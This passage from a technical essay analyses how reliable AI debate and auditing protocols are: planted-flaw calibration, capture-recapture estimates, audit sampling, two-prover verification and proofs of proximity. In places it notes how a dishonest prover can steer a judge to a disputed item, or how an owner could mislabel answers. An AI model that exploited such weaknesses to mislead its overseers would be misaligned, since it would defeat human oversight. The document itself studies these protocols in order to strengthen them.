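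Suppose a codebase is either sound or contains exactly one bug of this kind. If a challenger with the best run's success rate and a judge with s = 0.9 report no bug, a 50% belief that the codebase is sound should rise to only 55%. If there were ten such bugs and the challenger found each one independently, it would find at least one 90% of the time (own arithmetic). The absence of a reported bug is therefore much stronger evidence against many bugs than against a single one.

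When a challenger reports no flaw, the judge should also know how much effort went into the search. When Paina and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Luna from its lowest to its highest setting, the share of bugs it found rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and the cost rose from $8 to $131.

### Measuring the hit rate with planted flaws

When developers estimate r by planting flaws in copies of similar artifacts, they should use the same rewards and penalties as in real debates, because these affect what the challenger reports. If the judge also rules on each nomination, the test measures r × s directly.

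A small test leaves a wide margin of error. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), which is about AI code review, a perfect score on 12 cases gives a 95% lower bound of only 75%. To be 95% confident that r is at least 95%, a developer would need 59 successes out of 59 (own arithmetic). Repeated runs on the same artifact don't count as separate cases. The same paper compares two setups on the same eight cases and does not treat them as independent replications.

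Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Mahmud tested this with three versions of each of 42 hardware designs. One version was correct, one had a real bug from a language model, and one had an artificial bug made by changing a single operator. Together, the twelve model reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. One possible reason is that an artificial bug changes one visible symbol, while a language model's bug sits in code written to look right.

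Reviewers caught 98% of the artificial bugs and 94% of the real ones, so they missed real bugs three times as often. When reviewers find no bugs, how confident a developer should be in the code depends on this miss rate. A developer who estimated it from the artificial bugs would be too confident in code that passed review.

Planted flaws can be made more realistic. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found no evidence that programmers with more than five years of Python experience could reliably tell bugs inserted by a language model from natural ones. This suggests that artificial bugs can look natural, but not that they are equally hard to find. A developer could instead restore flaws that people once found and fixed, much as Paina and colleagues did by going back to old versions of the code. These flaws are natural, but they exclude any that nobody has noticed.

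The planted flaws should be similar in structure to the flaws of interest. A challenger's success at finding misspelled names in single passages is poor evidence that it can find contradictions between distant chapters. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes tests that plant errors in records of a financial agent's actions. The easiest errors break a rule within one record, harder ones appear only when an auditor compares records, and the hardest can be found only by recalculating a result.

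Those tests also show that an artifact may contain more flaws than the one an auditor names. When the records contained two errors, AI auditors reported exactly one in 62–100% of tasks, depending on the model and task, and both in 0–33%. This may be partly because the instructions did not explicitly ask for several findings. The answer key also covered only the rules the researchers had coded, so a high score would not show that an auditor can find other kinds of error.

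### Estimating what two challengers missed

Capture–recapture estimates the total number of flaws without planting any. Ecologists use it to count animals by marking the ones they catch, releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one challenger finds 20 real contradictions in a novel, another finds 15, and 10 are in both lists. The second challenger found half of the first one's 20. If it also found half of all the contradictions in the novel, its 15 are half the total, so there are

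20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together the challengers found 25, which leaves about five undiscovered. Software inspectors have used this method to decide when to stop. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) explains that when many defects were each found by only one inspector, the total is probably high.

The estimate of the total number of flaws is too low if both challengers find the same easy ones. Suppose a novel has 10 obvious contradictions that both always find, and 100 subtle ones. The first challenger finds a tenth of the subtle ones and the second finds a twentieth, independently of each other. On average, they find 20 and 15 contradictions in total, with 10.5 in common, so the formula gives about 29 (20 × 15 / 10.5), although the novel has 110 (own arithmetic).

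*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that account for differences in how easy bugs are to find or how skilled testers are. These versions help only if enough people or models search. The 2014 case study describes the need for many inspectors as a main weakness of existing methods.

Two AI challengers are especially likely to overlap. Paina and colleagues found that agents from different developers reported similar kinds of bugs. Wrong arithmetic, faulty comparisons and other local errors made up 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Incomplete handling of inputs made up 8% of the agents' findings and 18% of the fixes. Even within one type of bug, runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. Capture–recapture with two such runs would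 greatly underestimate the total.

Pairing an agent with human maintainers can cause the opposite error, an overestimate. The best run reported 8,285 bugs, and a panel of other models judged about 85% of findings across the agents valid. At that rate, roughly 7,000 of the run's bugs would be real. The run found 20.8% of the maintainers' bugs, and if it found the same share of all bugs, the 20 projects would contain about 34,000 (own arithmetic). Paina and colleagues expect maintainers to fix only 7,200 to 9,400 within ten years. Duplicate findings may explain part of the gap, but the agent and the maintainers also look for different things, so their small overlap inflates the estimate.

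*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) gives a related method for estimating the combined rate at which users meet undiscovered defects, rather than the number of defects. It divides the number of defects that exactly one user has reported by the number of users. On average, this estimate is no lower than the true rate. If six contradictions are each reported by only one of 200 readers, the estimate is 3% (own arithmetic). In simulations with 25 users, it averaged 0.293 against a true value of 0.277. The paper tests the method only on artificial data, where the true value is known.

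This method handles subtle flaws better, because a contradiction that almost no reader would notice adds almost nothing to the total. But it is the wrong measure for a back door in a codebase, because an attacker will look for the back door even though an ordinary user may never come across it.

### A combined design

Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, the auditor individually examines items for which any sampling risk would be unacceptable, such as a single payment large enough to distort the accounts, and samples from the rest. The auditor then projects the sample's error onto the items it was drawn from and adds the known errors in the individually examined items.

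A judge can do the same with nominations, and use planted flaws to find out what silence is worth.

| Part of the check | What it is for | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations | Rare, severe flaws | "This artifact contains at least these flaws" |
| Random sample of the remaining combinations | The flaw rate | "Fewer than 1% of the remaining pairs are contradictory" |
| Planted flaws in copies | Calibration | "This debate exposes 72% of flaws like the planted ones" |

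Suppose a series of ten novels has 5,000 passages, which form about 12.5 million pairs. The challenger nominates ten pairs as contradictory, and the judge accepts eight. The judge then checks 300 random pairs from the rest and finds no contradictions. The developer also plants one contradiction in each of 60 similar series, and the debate exposes 43 of them.

The judge can report that the series has at least eight contradictions and, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of the other pairs are contradictory. The power to detect a flaw like the planted ones is about 72%, with an uncertainty range of roughly 60% to 80%. Combining the two sets of checks would be a mistake, because eight contradictions in 310 pairs is 2.6%, which would imply more than 320,000 contradictions in the series (own arithmetic).

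If the author repairs the eight contradictions and the challenger finds nothing more, the 72% no longer applies, because this challenger has already missed any flaws that remain.

Random pairs also can't reveal an omission, such as when the heroine hides a letter and the author forgets about it. Similarly, auditors can't find unrecorded sales by sampling the sales records. The PCAOB suggests starting from a source that would include the missing items, such as shipping documents. For a novel, the judge could list the plot threads from the early chapters, draw a random sample of them, and ask the defender to name the passage that resolves each one.

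### Checking a total with two provers

Theoretical work shows that two competing provers can sometimes prove a claim about a whole artifact to a judge who checks only a single item. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) considers a learner who must choose the more accurate of two AI models. Finding the correct answer for even one input is expensive. For example, it may require a laboratory experiment if the models predict how proteins interact. Two powerful provers advise the learner, and one of them is honest.

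Only inputs on which the models disagree matter to the comparison, and these may be extremely rare. If each input consists of 30 yes-or-no values, there are about 1.07 billion possible inputs. If the models disagree on 1,000 of them, random sampling would find one about once in a million draws (own arithmetic).

The provers help the learner draw at random from this small set. The basic tool checks a total, and it would work as follows for contradictions in a novel.

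1. One prover states how many contradictory pairs the novel has, and how many fall in each half of a list of all pairs.
2. The other prover names a half whose total is wrong, if there is one.
3. The first prover splits that half again, and the two continue until a single pair remains.
4. The judge reads that pair.

If the original total is false, at least one of its halves must be false, so an honest opponent can trace the error to one pair. By our own calculation, this takes 17 rounds for the 500-passage novel. The provers then swap roles so the judge can check both.

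Once the learner has a random set of inputs on which the models disagree, each prover reports what it claims are the correct answers. If the provers agree, the learner accepts their answers, since one of them is honest. If they disagree, the learner runs one experiment on a disputed input and takes all the answers from the prover who was right about it. With high probability, the learner ends up with a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, for any chosen ε > 0. A learner with only one prover would have to check the ground truth on almost every input to do as well.

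The guarantee is weaker when some errors are worse than others, and the chosen model's average error can be up to 3 + ε times that of the better model. The provers also need enormous computing power in general. Canetti and colleagues show that even with a full description of both models, efficient provers could solve problems that computer scientists believe take exponential time. One exception is when each model depends on only a few known inputs.

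For the novel, an honest prover would have to judge all 124,750 pairs to know the true total for every half. Without those totals, it has to guess which half to follow, as a challenger does in an obfuscated argument. The protocol also assumes that the judge and the honest prover agree about every pair. If they disagree about one borderline contradiction, a dishonest prover can steer the search to it and win.

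### Proofs of proximity

A proof of proximity requires only one prover but allows the artifact to have a few flaws. *A Structural Theorem for Local Algorithms* (Dall'Agnol, Gur and Lachish, 2020) describes a verifier that has a short written proof and reads only a few places in a huge input. The verifier must usually accept a valid input with a correct proof, and usually reject an input that is far from valid, whatever the proof. An accepted input is therefore probably close to a valid one.

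This is similar to the test for triangle-free graphs, except that the verifier also gets a proof. Gur and Rothblum found a property for which a proof of length proportional to log n lets the verifier read only a fixed number of places, however large the input is. Without the proof, a tester would have to read close to all n places.

Dall'Agnol and colleagues prove that the advantage can't be much larger. If a verifier with a proof of length p can check a property by reading q places, a tester without the proof needs to read at most about p × n^(1 − 1/(c·q² log² q)) places, where n is the length of the input and c is a constant. For a short proof and a fixed q, this is a shrinking share of the input as n grows, but it may shrink very slowly. If the exponent were 0.99, a tester would still read about 76% of an input with a trillion places (own arithmetic, ignoring the proof length). The theorem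 limits the advantage in principle, but a human judge with a proof could still avoid nearly all the reading.

In a proof of proximity, the verifier may accept a novel with one contradictory pair, just as an unaided tester may. A defender can use such a proof to show that flaws are rare, but exposing a single flaw still takes a challenger who can name it.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) applies the idea to rates. A model's owner claims, for example, that 2% of its answers are harmful, and an auditor wants to check this without having people label thousands of answers. The number of labels needed depends on g, the gap between the inaccuracy the auditor tolerates and the inaccuracy the auditor must catch. An auditor working alone needs about 1/g² labels, but only about 1/g with the owner's help.

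The simplest version is a spot check. For a gap of one percentage point, the owner labels 10,000 random answers (ignoring constant factors). The auditor confirms that the average matches the claim and relabels a few answers at random. To shift the average by one percentage point, the owner must mislabel at least one answer in 100, so 299 random checks would catch a false label 95% of the time (own arithmetic).

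The same method could estimate, with little effort, the share of contradictory pairs in a long series of novels. The defender would label 10,000 random pairs, and the judge would recheck about 300. A challenger who could name a false label would save the judge most of those checks. But one false label proves only that the defender made a mistake, not that the claimed rate is wrong. Canetti and colleagues' learner can draw a stronger conclusion because their honest prover never makes mistakes.

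The owner's help reduces the number of labels but not always the number of samples. Couteau and colleagues prove that if the answers come from real users, the auditor must generally collect about 1/g² fresh examples, whatever the owner does. If a public program generates the test inputs, about 1/g examples are enough. The owner can label one set for many auditors if a lottery or other public source of randomness chooses the set after the model is final. The certificate then applies to the generated inputs, and real users may behave differently.

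People may also disagree about what counts as harmful, or as a contradiction. The protocol for this case works only if g is more than twice the average disagreement between the owner's labels and the auditor's. With a gap of five percentage points and an average disagreement of two, only one point remains after subtracting twice the disagreement, and the auditor needs about 500 labels instead of 20, again leaving aside constant factors (own arithmetic). If the defender and the judge of the 500-passage novel disagreed about 0.5% of pairs, this protocol could certify the share of contradictions only if the gap exceeded one percentage point, or about 1,250 pairs.
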